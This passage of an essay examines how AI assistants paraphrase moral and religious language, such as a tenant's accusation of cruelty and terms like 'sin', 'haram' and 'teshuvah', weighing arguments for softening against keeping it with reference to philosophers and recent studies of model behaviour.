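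The case for standard English therefore supports changing the tenant's dialect when she asks for it, but not weakening what she says, since standard English also has the words "accuse" and "cruelty." Whether the letter should also keep her anger is a separate question, which depends partly on whether the anger is apt, meaning that it fits the wrong the landlord did.

April Baker-Bell, a scholar of Black language and education, objects in *Linguistic Justice* (2020) to telling Black students to switch to standard English so that others won't discriminate against them. She argues that this leaves the prejudice in place and makes its targets responsible for avoiding it. Her objection applies more strongly to institutions than to individual speakers. A tenant with a leaking roof can reasonably send whichever version of her complaint is more likely to get the roof repaired. A housing association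 that runs every incoming letter through a standardising assistant makes that choice for her, and its staff may never learn to read the letters its tenants actually write.

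## Religious moral language and its translation into secular terms

Religious accusations are hard to put into secular English because it often has no word that makes the same claim. Dialect is easier to paraphrase, since standard English has the words an assistant needs to restate a tenant's accusation without weakening it. Suppose a preacher tells her congregation, "A landlord who takes rent for rooms that make children ill is sinning against those children and against God. Let him repent and pay the money back." An assistant summarises this as "The speaker described poor housing as harmful and encouraged landlords to do better."

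The summary leaves out the children the preacher said the landlord had wronged and the repayment she demanded from him. Someone who doesn't believe in God may still feel that it has removed only religious decoration.

### What "sin", "haram" and "teshuvah" mean

In Christian teaching a sin is an offence against God, whoever else it hurts. In Psalm 51, which tradition links to King David's adultery with Bathsheba and the killing of her husband, the speaker tells God, "Against you, you only, have I sinned." The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* also calls sin a failure to love one's neighbour, and says a sinner must repair the harm as far as possible, for example by returning stolen goods or restoring the reputation of someone he slandered. Most Protestants confess directly to God and deny that anyone can earn forgiveness through such acts, but a Protestant preacher can still tell a landlord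 to return the rent.

The phrase "harmful behaviour", used in place of "sin", doesn't identify an authority or a victim. It also implies effects that the preacher may not have claimed. Envy can be a sin even if the envious person never acts on it. A landlord whose neglected flat has, by luck, made nobody ill can deny causing harm, but a preacher might still call his indifference a sin.

"Haram" is the strictest of five categories into which Muslim jurists traditionally sort acts: obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked and forbidden. A person deserves punishment for doing a forbidden act but not for doing a disliked one, though avoiding a disliked act earns a reward. If an imam says that charging interest is haram and an assistant writes that he does "not recommend" it, the assistant has moved interest into a milder legal category and made a religious prohibition read like financial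 advice.

The Qur'an (16:116) warns people against declaring things lawful or forbidden on their own authority, so an imam who says "haram" is reporting what he takes to be God's ruling. Violating that ruling also creates specific duties that ignoring a recommendation does not. The Qur'an (2:279) tells lenders who repent of taking interest that they may keep their capital, which means giving up the interest. In the thirteenth century the Syrian scholar al-Nawawi wrote that a person who repents must stop the sin, regret it and resolve never to repeat it, and must also restore whatever he took if he violated someone else's rights.

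An assistant could also err the other way and report a disliked act as forbidden. Models don't know Islamic law well enough to correct an imam. *JaleesBench* (2026) cites a test covering seven schools of Islamic jurisprudence in which the best model was right only 68% of the time. But an assistant that keeps the imam's category doesn't need to know whether his ruling is correct.

"Teshuvah", the Hebrew word for repentance, literally means "return". In the *Mishneh Torah*, a twelfth-century code of Jewish law, Maimonides requires the wrongdoer to give up the sin, regret it, resolve not to repeat it and confess it aloud. If he wronged another person, even the Day of Atonement brings no forgiveness until he has paid what he owes and appeased the victim. If the victim refuses to forgive him, the wrongdoer has to come back with three friends and ask again, up to three times.

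A rabbi who tells a landlord to do teshuvah (repentance) is accusing him of wrongdoing and telling him to face his tenants. The paraphrase "The rabbi encouraged self-improvement" leaves out both the accusation and the instruction. A person can pursue self-improvement without having wronged anyone, and he decides for himself when he has improved enough.

Like "cruelty", religious moral terms both describe and evaluate. But part of what they describe is a relationship with God, which even a severe secular word such as "atrocious" would leave out. A short explanation usually works better than a secular substitute.

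| Original | Secular paraphrase | Paraphrase that an outsider can follow |
|---|---|---|
| "Withholding a worker's wages is a sin." | The preacher says that late payment is harmful. | The preacher says that withholding wages is a sin, an offence against God as well as the worker. |
| "Charging interest is haram." | The imam does not recommend charging interest. | The imam says that God forbids charging interest. |
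| "He must do teshuvah for what he did to his tenants." | The rabbi encourages him to work on himself. | The rabbi says that he must repent, which includes repaying his tenants and asking their forgiveness. |

The explanation of a religious term has to come from the speaker's own tradition. "Penance" would be a familiar English word for the Jewish concept of teshuvah, but it would make many readers picture a priest. The assistant also has to notice when a religious word is used in a non-religious sense. Someone who says it would be a sin to waste the last slice of cake is not making a religious accusation.

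In "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963), one of Martin Luther King's arguments against segregation depends on the word "sinful". King calls segregation politically, economically and sociologically unsound, and also "morally wrong and sinful". He then cites the theologian Paul Tillich's view that sin is separation, and presents segregation as an expression of that separation. If a paraphrase replaces "sinful" with "harmful", the reference to Tillich no longer makes sense, because Tillich was defining sin.

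### Whether the state needs a translation

King also gave a reason that doesn't depend on God. He wrote that a law is unjust if a majority forces a minority to obey it but doesn't make it binding on itself. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether religious citizens owe others a secular reason when they argue about laws.

John Rawls held that laws on constitutional matters and basic justice need reasons that people of every faith and none could reasonably accept, because the state enforces those laws on all of them. He called this kind of reasoning public reason. In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997) he added what he called the proviso, under which people may bring religious doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that "in due course" they also offer political reasons strong enough to support the same conclusion. This duty is moral rather than legal, and it falls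 mainly on judges, officials and candidates, and on citizens when they vote on such matters. It doesn't apply to sermons, which belong to what Rawls called the background culture.

In *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), a debate with Robert Audi, Nicholas Wolterstorff objected to the rule that citizens should decide questions of justice on nonreligious grounds. He argued that many believers think they ought to base these decisions on their religion, so the rule requires them to act against their convictions and burdens them more than it burdens secular citizens. Wolterstorff would let people argue from whatever reasons they have, as long as they stay civil, respect the law and aim at justice rather than their own advantage. His view is less attractive to someone who has to obey a law based only on a scripture she rejects.

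Jürgen Habermas tried to meet both concerns in "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006). He accepted Wolterstorff's objection for ordinary citizens, who may speak in purely religious terms even if they can't think of a secular equivalent. But parliaments, courts and ministries may justify their decisions only in language accessible to everyone, so somebody has to translate religious contributions before these institutions can use them as justifications. Habermas would even let the president of a parliament strike religious justifications from the official record. He wanted secular citizens to share the work of translation and to be open to learning from it.

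Suppose a legislative committee is considering a bill to make landlords refund rent for unsafe flats, and a staff member asks an AI assistant what the preacher said.

| Philosopher | Summary for the congregation | Summary for the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Keep the religious reasons. | Keep them, but legislators who rely on them must also give political reasons in due course. |
| Habermas | Keep the religious reasons. | Translate whatever the committee will use to justify the bill. |
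| Wolterstorff | Keep the religious reasons. | Keep them, so that legislators hear her actual reasons. |

None of them gives the assistant a reason to secularise the sermon for the people who heard it. They disagree about the reasons a legislature may give for a law, and an attributed summary is not a reason for a law. The committee can learn that a preacher called the landlords' conduct a sin without basing the bill on her theology. Rawls thought it could be useful for citizens to declare their religious views, because others can then see why those citizens support the constitution.

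Habermas's requirement matters more if the assistant is drafting the committee's official justification. A good translation might be "Landlords who profit from a hazard violate the equal dignity of the children who live with it, and should return the money." This still identifies a wrong, its victims and a remedy. It also follows Habermas's own example of a successful translation, in which the idea that humans are made in the image of God becomes the idea that all humans have equal dignity. "Poor housing is harmful" would be a bad translation even by his standards, because it leaves out claims that have secular equivalents.

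The assistant shouldn't attribute the argument from dignity to the preacher, who never made it. If a speaker has given secular reasons, as King did, the assistant can use those.

In a speech in October 2001, Habermas said that "something was lost" when sin was translated into guilt, and breaking God's commands into breaking human laws. He had in mind the wish for forgiveness and the suffering of past victims, which no court can undo.

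### How often models mention religion

The main studies of religion and AI from 2026 test how models answer questions or judge claims, not how they paraphrase religious writing. The studies can suggest which moral vocabulary a model tends to use when it chooses its own words, but not whether it would remove "sin" when paraphrasing a sermon.

Much of this work comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). Its members are researchers at Baylor, Notre Dame, Yeshiva and Brigham Young University (BYU), which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" Another model checked each answer for any mention of a religious idea, practice or leader. On average, 8.4% of answers mentioned one.

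The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religion in an answer to such questions. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that both expectations and mentions of religion were highest for grief and loss, where people expected it 59% of the time and models mentioned it 16% of the time. Both were lowest for ethical questions, such as whether friends may lie to each other, at 45% and 5%.

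These figures exaggerate the general difference between people and models, because the researchers kept only the 150 of 343 questions with the greatest mismatch. They had also chosen most of the original questions by asking a model which ones would probably need religion in a good answer. The survey asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", not about what participants wanted from an assistant. Their average rating was about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "maybe". Wingate and colleagues accept that expectations and behaviour are not strictly comparable.

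A correlation across all 343 questions avoids the selection problem. If models mentioned religion mainly where people expected it, the two sets of scores would be strongly correlated, but the correlation was only 0.257. So models don't seem to be following people's expectations and just applying a stricter threshold for mentioning religion.

A good answer does not always need to include what people expect, though. Participants often expected an answer to "How old is the universe?" to mention religion. GPT-5.4 gave only the age, about 13.8 billion years, which may well be all that someone asking the question wants.

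GPT-5.4's answer to another question is more relevant to translating teshuvah. A user says they made many mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. The model suggests working out what can still be fixed, apologising to the people they hurt and making rules for the next year. Wingate and colleagues object that the answer leaves out confession, repentance and absolution. It does, but it also includes much of what Maimonides required, such as repair, apology and a resolution to change. Although God is missing, it is a far better secular version of teshuvah than "self-improvement". The researchers present it as an answer without religion, even though it ends by suggesting a "spiritual advisor" as one of the people to talk to.

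Their paper is also inconsistent about when models leave religion out. It concludes that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death or truth than for practical troubles such as grief. But it also reports relatively high scores for grief, and grief has the highest rate in the figures Axios published.

### Grading answers by Christian criteria

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) introduced FAI-C, a benchmark of 807 questions about areas of life such as relationships, money and faith. Language models graded the answers of 20 models, first by general criteria for a good life and then in the role of a Christian expert.

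| Area | Points lost | Score by Christian criteria | Score by general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 17 | 61 | 78 |
| Faith | 31 | 48 | 79 |
| Happiness | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Meaning | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Finances | 16 | 67 | 83 |
| Relationships | 11 | 73 | 84 |
| Character | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Health | 5 | 75 | 80 |

Skytland and colleagues attribute the drop to "procedural secularism", their term for answers that avoid theological commitments, put individual choice and well-being first, and draw their moral language from therapy or broad consensus.

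One example is a user who is struggling to forgive a close friend. The typical answer calls forgiveness a tool for the user's own healing and suggests journaling or a therapist. The answer that scores well says that scripture calls us to forgive as God has forgiven us, and suggests prayer and perhaps a pastor. Both encourage forgiveness, but only the second makes it a duty. If an assistant summarised a sermon on forgiveness in the terms of the first answer, it would replace a command with advice about feeling better.

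A drop in scores is unsurprising when graders apply a standard that most of the questions don't mention. Scores for the same answers might drop just as much under Buddhist or utilitarian criteria, which the researchers didn't try. They also didn't test requests for a Christian answer, though they say models can write one when asked directly. A sermon strongly suggests which vocabulary to use, so a model may well include more theology when summarising one than when answering a stranger's question about forgiveness.

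The researchers work at Gloo, a technology company that sells AI products to churches and other faith organisations, so it benefits commercially if ordinary models appear to serve Christians badly. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) states that only one system in the first round did better under the Christian criteria than under the general ones, a DeepSeek model with Gloo's own guardrails. Gloo's commercial interest is a reason to want another team to replicate the findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

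Gloo's second round, in June 2026, covered 36 models without those guardrails. The average drop in the faith scores was almost the same, at 30 points, but the overall gap had narrowed. Gloo warns that the narrowing may only reflect which models it tested. Individual models' scores can also be unstable. A model listed as GPT-5.2 lost 17 points under the Christian criteria in the first round and 4 in the second.

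### The worry about proselytising

If assistants mention religion too rarely, they could be made to mention it more, but some users may not welcome that. A grieving atheist who asks how to get through the week, for example, could reasonably feel that an assistant that brought up prayer was trying to convert her. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that companies may worry about this, and CEFE-AI (2026) describes its own work as "not a proselytizing effort". The researchers reply that never mentioning religion isn't neutral either, because it makes secular advice the default. They suggest that an assistant could offer religious support as one option or ask whether the user would like it.

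An assistant that brings up religion also has to decide which religion, and another CEFE-AI study suggests that models wouldn't treat them all alike. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell each of 20 models that they had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn to another. The study covered all 182 possible switches among 14 groups, which included atheists and agnostics. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed well with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies.

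On average, models were more encouraging towards people joining than leaving Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and more encouraging towards people leaving than joining Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. If they treated all faiths alike, they would encourage joining and leaving about equally. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics. The results also varied by model, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favouring Buddhism and Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 disfavouring it.

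Some of these differences may be justified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user that former Jehovah's Witnesses report high psychological costs of leaving, and someone thinking of joining might want to know that. Israelsen and colleagues decline to call every difference a bias, since religions differ in what they demand and how readily they accept newcomers. BYU is less careful in its announcement, calling the differences biases throughout.

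The study does not show whether paraphrase is uneven in the same way. If it is, an assistant might fully report a former Jehovah's Witness's accusation that her congregation shunned her, but soften the same accusation against a Catholic parish to "disappointment". Researchers could test this by changing only the name of the faith in a letter.

Proselytising is much less of a worry in paraphrase than in advice, because the author has already decided how much religion to include. An assistant that changes a secular campaigner's "injustice" to "sin" attributes to him a belief he may not hold, and changing a preacher's "sin" to "injustice" is the same mistake. An assistant that keeps the preacher's word and attributes it to her isn't trying to convert anyone.

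### Changing the vocabulary of a spiritual claim

Secular wording can also affect whether the next reader believes a religious speaker, at least when that reader is a model. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models vague New Age statements, such as one about "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Each statement was attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader, and the models rated its credibility from 1 to 7. Each model did this once as itself and once in the role of real survey participants, for twelve comparisons in total.

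People in an earlier study across 24 countries had rated the physicist more credible, 4.34 to 3.69. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve comparisons and the two about equally in the others. Guan then kept the sentence structure but replaced the spiritual vocabulary with physics terms such as "entropy". The new statements were just as empty, but the spiritual leader's ratings fell in all twelve comparisons, by 0.40 to 4.60 points, while the physicist's rose by at most 0.89.

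A second experiment compared two words that a paraphraser might easily swap. The models played people who held a religious belief without knowing how it worked, and then heard a trusted expert call the explanation either "unknown" or "a mystery". In the original study with people, both words lowered confidence in religious beliefs by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Among the models, "a mystery" had little effect, ranging from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.09, while "unknown" lowered confidence by 0.12 to 0.63.

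If one assistant summarises a theologian's essay and changes "mystery" to "unknown", a second assistant that answers questions about her from the summary might treat her belief as less secure than if it had read her own words. This goes beyond what Guan tested, since the experiments collected only numerical ratings, and the first of them used only two statements of each kind. No people rated the physics versions, so human reactions might differ.

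### The closest tests of paraphrase

No published study appears to have tested how assistants paraphrase sermons, religious rulings or other religious moral writing. The closest work is on translation. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four models translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture into English from Pali, an ancient Indian language. They compared each result with three respected human translations, which often differ from one another. If a model's version was much further from the average of the three than the human versions were, a panel of three other models classified it as either wrong or merely different.

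The panel examined 1,203 such translations and found 865 acceptable. Another 169 had major errors, which would seriously mislead a reader. Of these, 52 left something out, 35 got a doctrinal term wrong, 22 confused who did what, and 18 reversed a denial or made a similar mistake. Grok 4.3 produced more than two-thirds of the major errors.

In one Buddhist passage, the daughters of Māra, the tempter, promise their father that they will tie up the Buddha, who has upset him, and bring the Buddha under Māra's power. One model had them tell their father, "we will bind you", which made him the captive. A summary that made the same mistake with an accusation would blame the victim.

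The 169 major errors are about 2.5% of the 6,800 translations. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because one of the researchers checked 200 translations below the cut-off for review and found three more major errors. Even so, the result is fairly encouraging about models' ability to convey religious ideas in another language when asked for a translation. But a summary gives them much more freedom to replace an unfamiliar idea with a familiar one, and Metzger and colleagues had no separate category for moral judgments that became milder.

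Other tools for checking translations and summaries would probably miss a change from "sin" to "harm". *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) found relatively little religious bias in translations by older open models. But its automatic check flagged a translation only if a sensitive word or name had appeared or disappeared and the text's similarity to a human translation was below 0.75. One changed word in a long passage would rarely lower the similarity that far. The instructions for judging summaries in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow broader terms in place of specific ones if the original information remains. A judge who thinks of sin as a kind of harmful behaviour could therefore accept "harmful behaviour" as faithful.

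Telling an assistant to preserve religious language would help only where it recognises the language as religious. In *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025), researchers asked language models to find religious sentences in texts about the environment, and one attempt missed expressions such as "sacred earth" and "Mother Earth". An assistant that also missed them might change "They poisoned the sacred earth" to "They contaminated the soil", and a reader would no longer know that the author was accusing the polluters of desecration.

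## Arguments for softening moral language and for keeping it

Suppose the tenant's first draft had been angrier: "You heartless coward, you KNEW about the mould and let my children breathe it for two winters! That is cruelty, and you owe us an apology!" An assistant could remove the capitals, the exclamation marks and "heartless coward". The letter would lose a judgment of the landlord's character, but it would still state what he did, call it cruelty and demand an apology as something he owes. If the assistant then wrote that she "expresses concern about mould", the accusation, the charge of cruelty and the demand would disappear too.

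Deleting "heartless coward" and deleting the accusation both soften the letter, but most arguments for softening give a decent reason for the first edit and a poor one for the second.

### Better results for the author

The most practical argument appeals to the author's own interests:

1. People who complain to an institution usually want something from it, such as repairs or money.
2. Institutions give more to people who complain calmly.
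3. An assistant should help its users get what they want.
4. Therefore an assistant should soften their complaints.

The best evidence comes from complaints about American banks and other financial companies. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between March 2015 and March 2024. They counted a complaint as probably AI-written if a commercial detection program gave it a score of at least 99%. The share of such complaints rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8%. Companies granted relief (money or some other remedy) in 49.3% of the probable AI complaints and 39.9% of the probable human ones.

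People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so this gap doesn't show that AI caused the better results. The researchers therefore used two features of the complainant's postal area, the share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. These features make people more likely to use AI but should have no other effect on how a company treats them. The estimated benefit was 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Neither feature predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, which is reassuring, although something else about these areas could have changed after 2022.

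Shin and colleagues attribute the benefit to presentation, partly because it remained when they controlled for each complaint's content. But they measured content with embeddings, which can barely capture whether a letter blames anyone, so AI might have helped some people by stating more clearly what the company had done wrong.

Their experiments control the content better because the researchers had ChatGPT edit real complaints without changing the facts. Participants imagined handling complaints for a company and rated how likely they would be to offer money, from 1 to 7.

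| Participants | What ChatGPT was asked to improve | Average gain over the unedited complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 301 people in the US | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.31 |
| 303 graduates who had worked in finance | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.32 |
| 406 people who had worked in finance | Clarity, with length kept about the same | 0.17 |

None of these edits aimed to make the complaints calmer or more polite. When the researchers asked another 212 people what they would want to improve in such complaints, politeness scored 2.86 and clarity 3.78. So the experiments support clear writing more than gentle writing.

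They can't fully separate tone from clarity, however. An earlier version of the paper, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023), includes ratings of complaints that ChatGPT had edited only for clarity. The edits raised the complaints' clarity ratings by 1.53 points on a seven-point scale, but raised their professionalism ratings by 2.23. Making a complaint clearer evidently also changed its tone, and may have removed some of the anger. An experiment would have to vary tone and clarity independently to find out which persuaded people.

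In the AI systems Priest tested, the content of an accusation probably matters far more than its tone. On a scale from 0 (no remedy) to 2 (money), adding a documented bank error and a financial loss to 200 complaints raised GPT-4o-mini's average decision by 1.17. Its average differed by at most about 0.03 between writing styles. Attributing the problem to the customer's own mistake, or to terms the customer had agreed to, lowered the average for all three systems by 0.30 to 0.41.

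Priest's plain, polite rewrites were more formal and less emotional than the original complaints, but GPT-4o-mini responded to the changed facts almost exactly as strongly as before. A complaint can therefore lose some emotion and still keep what a decision depends on, at least when an AI system makes the decision.

The argument from results counts against the paraphrase "expresses concern about mould", which leaves out that the landlord knew about the mould, the fact most likely to get the tenant a remedy. The argument also assumes that she mainly wants repairs or money. If she wants the landlord to admit what he did, a letter that never mentions his fault fails even if it gets her a dehumidifier.

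### Protecting the accused, and protecting the author from a lawsuit

The landlord has interests too, and they support a different argument:

1. A false accusation can do serious harm to an innocent person.
2. An assistant that has only the accuser's text can't tell whether the accusation is true.
3. A softer accusation does less harm if it turns out to be false.
4. Therefore an assistant should soften accusations that nobody has proved.

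This argument is strongest when the tenant wants to post her accusation online, where hundreds of people might read it before the landlord knows it exists. But softening protects a guilty landlord as much as an innocent one, and the assistant doesn't know which he is.

Vagueness can also hurt the accused. A summary that mentions "serious concerns about the landlord's conduct towards children" lets readers imagine something much worse than mould. It also gives an innocent landlord nothing specific to rebut, whereas he could use his inspection records to answer the charge that he knew about the mould. The summary would protect him better if it stated that charge, attributed it to the tenant and noted that nobody has investigated it.

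The second part of the argument is that softening protects the author from a defamation claim. The risk depends heavily on who reads the letter. In England and Wales, a person can't sue over a statement that nobody else has seen, so a letter the tenant sends only to the landlord carries little risk. If she complains to a housing association with a duty to investigate such matters, the law will usually protect her as long as she acts without malice. An online post would generally lack both protections.

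Her claim that "the landlord knew about the mould" is probably a bigger legal risk than the word "cruelty", because it is a statement of fact and she might have to prove it. "That is cruelty" comes straight after her reasons and reads like an opinion. The Defamation Act 2013 protects an honest opinion if the writer indicates its basis and an honest person could have held it on the facts. An assistant worried about a lawsuit would therefore help her more by asking how she knows than by replacing "cruelty" with "unfortunate". If she emailed him photographs on 3 October, she can say so, which makes the letter safer and stronger. Other countries have different rules, but asking for evidence is useful almost anywhere.

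### Helping opponents talk

Some people favour softer language because they want both sides to keep talking:

1. People stop listening when they feel attacked.
2. Softer wording makes them feel respected, so they go on listening.
3. Keeping the conversation going matters more than expressing every judgment at full strength.
4. Therefore an assistant should soften what opponents write to each other.

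In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who didn't for an online chat (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three alternatives before they sent certain messages. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one made the message more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit the message or keep the original.

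The partners benefited most. When the writer had received at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than in chats without AI, and their willingness to respect opponents' views was 2.5 points higher. The increase in respect was about 6 points when the writer had received all four planned rounds of suggestions. The writers also became more respectful of their opponents, but they did not rate the conversation as clearly better. The suggestions had no detectable effect on anyone's opinion about guns.

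The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Only 44% of participants had been in chats that ran to the planned length, so the 6-point figure depends on the assumption that the suggestions didn't influence who stayed. The number of accepted suggestions is also unclear. The paper reports 1,798 out of 2,742, but its text analysis covers 899 replaced messages, exactly half the accepted number.

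The benefit can't be attributed to politeness alone. About 40% of the accepted suggestions were the polite kind, and the rest restated or acknowledged the partner's view. Writers saw all three options together and picked one, so their effects can't be separated. The accepted messages also contained more hedges than the originals. Argyle and colleagues checked that the accepted messages covered the same topics as the originals, but a message can still be about school shootings and no longer blame anyone for them.

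No direct replication seems to have appeared. In the closest later experiment, *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 557 people discussed divisive political topics in small groups and could move to another group after each three-minute discussion. Some had no help, some received GPT-4o suggestions for expressing their own view, and others received suggestions that also took account of the rest of the group's views.

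Only the suggestions that considered other people's views made the groups more politically mixed. On average, clustering among people who agreed with each other fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. Participants rarely changed their own position, so they seem to have become more willing to talk to people they disagreed with. These suggestions were also warmer, so this experiment can't separate the effect of tone from that of attention to others either. It does suggest that help with writing isn't enough by itself to make groups more mixed.

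*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that online political discussion became more civil in tone but more polarised in content after ChatGPT's release. Even comments that the researchers classified as human-written became more civil. Evidently, a calmer tone doesn't guarantee agreement or require anyone to give up a judgment.

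*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* also tested how people react to comments rewritten to sound more open to the other side without changing their verdict. Participants saw original and rewritten versions of 100 comments, half written by people and half by models. They rated the quality of both versions and chose the one they thought the person at fault would be more likely to listen to. The researchers conclude that people value this openness. However, the participants were onlookers and may be wrong about what would persuade the person at fault.

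The tenant's dispute differs from a debate about gun laws because she is accusing the other party of harming her children. She may want an official decision rather than a conversation. Even if she does want to talk, she can use the techniques from these experiments to acknowledge the landlord's position without withdrawing anything. She could write, "I understand that repairs are expensive. You still knew about the mould and let my children breathe it for two winters."

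### Leaving the reader to judge

The last argument for softening concerns the reader's freedom to decide:

1. Readers should draw their own moral conclusions from the facts.
2. Words such as "cruelty" push them towards a conclusion.
3. A paraphrase that gives only the facts removes this pressure.
4. Therefore a paraphrase should leave such words out.

Many people expect news to use restrained language, and there is evidence that they trust it more when it does. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), participants found headlines more trustworthy after an AI model had reworded them to reduce bias. The estimated gain in trustworthiness was 0.27 overall and 0.16 among liberals, who did not see the reworded headlines as significantly less biased against their own side. Khatiwada and colleagues similarly found that extreme language made news articles seem less trustworthy.

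However, readers might trust a calm summary more and still know less about the dispute, because it doesn't tell them that anyone accused the landlord. Calm wording can also sway readers, as the "officer-involved" headlines did in the experiment by Moreno-Medina and colleagues. "The children were exposed to mould" would sway them in the landlord's favour.

The tenant's judgment is also one of the facts. A housing officer ruling on her complaint needs to know what she alleges, just as jurors need to hear the charge before deciding whether the prosecution has proved it. Describing the charge to jurors as a concern would not protect their independence.

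The argument for softening moral language works better for a reader who asks only for the facts, such as the contractor who has to treat the walls. But a list of damp rooms written for the contractor would mislead the housing officer if it were presented as a summary of the tenant's complaint.

### An accusation can be true

The simplest argument for keeping moral force is that an accusation makes a factual claim. If a tenant says the landlord knew about the mould, and he did, a paraphrase that omits this leaves out a truth about him and misreports what the tenant claimed.

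A summary of a complaint can mislead by leaving out the most serious claim, because readers reasonably assume that the summary includes it. If they read that the tenant "expresses concern about mould", they will wrongly conclude that she didn't accuse the landlord of anything worse. Every summary omits some true claims, so omission alone isn't a fault. Leaving out the colour of the curtains, for example, wouldn't mislead readers in this way.

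Even if "cruelty" mainly expresses an attitude, as Stevenson thought, readers of the paraphrase would think the tenant's attitude is milder than it is. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that ordinary moral judgments are claims but are all false. An accurate report has to include them even if he was right. A historian who thinks astrology is nonsense still has to record what the king's astrologer predicted.

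A more practical reply is that the accusation may be false, so repeating it could spread a falsehood. That is a good reason to attribute the accusation to whoever made it, but not to delete it, partly because nobody can clear the landlord of an accusation that isn't in the file.

### Anger that fits the wrong

Defenders of calm language can accept all of this and still object to anger. They might say that an angry letter will only make the landlord defensive. In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Srinivasan (2018) argues that even if this is true, it does not settle whether the letter writer should be angry.

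Srinivasan begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union. The writer James Baldwin described how Black Americans' unpaid labour had built much of the country's wealth. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, agreed that their situation was "dastardly" but warned that insisting on past wrongs would only harm them. Srinivasan thinks Buckley changed the subject by addressing whether anger does any good rather than whether it is apt.

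Her example from private life is an unfaithful lover who tells his partner not to get angry because anger will only make him cheat more. He may be right about that, but he wrongs his partner a second time by treating a justified response to betrayal as a practical inconvenience.

For Srinivasan, anger is apt only if someone has done wrong, and the angry person knows about it, is angry for that reason, and is angry in proportion to the wrong. If the landlord did know about the mould, the tenant's anger probably meets these conditions. It wouldn't if he had never heard of the problem, or if she were still trying to ruin him thirty years after he had apologised and repaired the flat.

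Srinivasan argues that apt anger is valuable even when it achieves nothing. She compares it to appreciating beauty. Someone who knows that a painting is beautiful but feels nothing when looking at it is missing something, and so is someone who recognises injustice but is unmoved by it. Anger is also a way of calling on other people to recognise the wrong. If anger will make things worse, a victim has to choose between responding fittingly to the injustice and improving her situation. Srinivasan calls this forced choice "affective injustice", a second wrong on top of the original one.

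Martha Nussbaum makes the best-known case against anger in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), where she argues that ordinary anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. An angry person may believe that this suffering will make up for the harm, but hurting the landlord wouldn't heal the children's lungs. Or she may want to lower the wrongdoer's status, which revenge can do, but Nussbaum considers this a morally poor aim. Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger, in which a person recognises that something is outrageous and turns at once to preventing it from happening again.

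Srinivasan replies that people often want recognition rather than revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the pain the betrayal caused, and may even want that understanding to hurt, without wishing the friend any other harm. The tenant's letter supports Srinivasan, since the tenant asks for an apology and not for the landlord's ruin. Nussbaum's criticism would fit better if the tenant tried to embarrass the landlord by sending copies to the landlord's friends.

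Other philosophers disagree about how much Nussbaum's exception allows. In *Calm Down, You'll Make It Worse*, Roux (2025) argues that Transition-Anger is a clear case of affective injustice because it requires victims to move on from apt anger as quickly as they can. *Reframing Affective Injustice* doubts that we can call anger apt, though it treats anger as natural, perhaps permissible and sometimes useful. It also finds some truth in the warning that anger is counterproductive.

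Bertram (2019), who finds Srinivasan persuasive, points out in *Haters gonna hate* that we can't judge whether anger is apt without an independent account of what is wrong. An assistant faces a more basic problem, since it doesn't know whether the landlord knew about the mould. It therefore has no basis for endorsing the tenant's anger, adding to it, or removing it as excessive.

A critic could suggest that the tenant feel as angry as she likes but write calmly. Srinivasan resists sharply separating anger from its expression, because for many people a raised voice is part of being angry. That is convincing for someone shouting at a protest but less so for someone revising a letter the next morning. The tenant can write "I am angry about this" in a calm sentence, and the landlord will understand. But she can't communicate her anger in a letter if an assistant has removed every sign of it.

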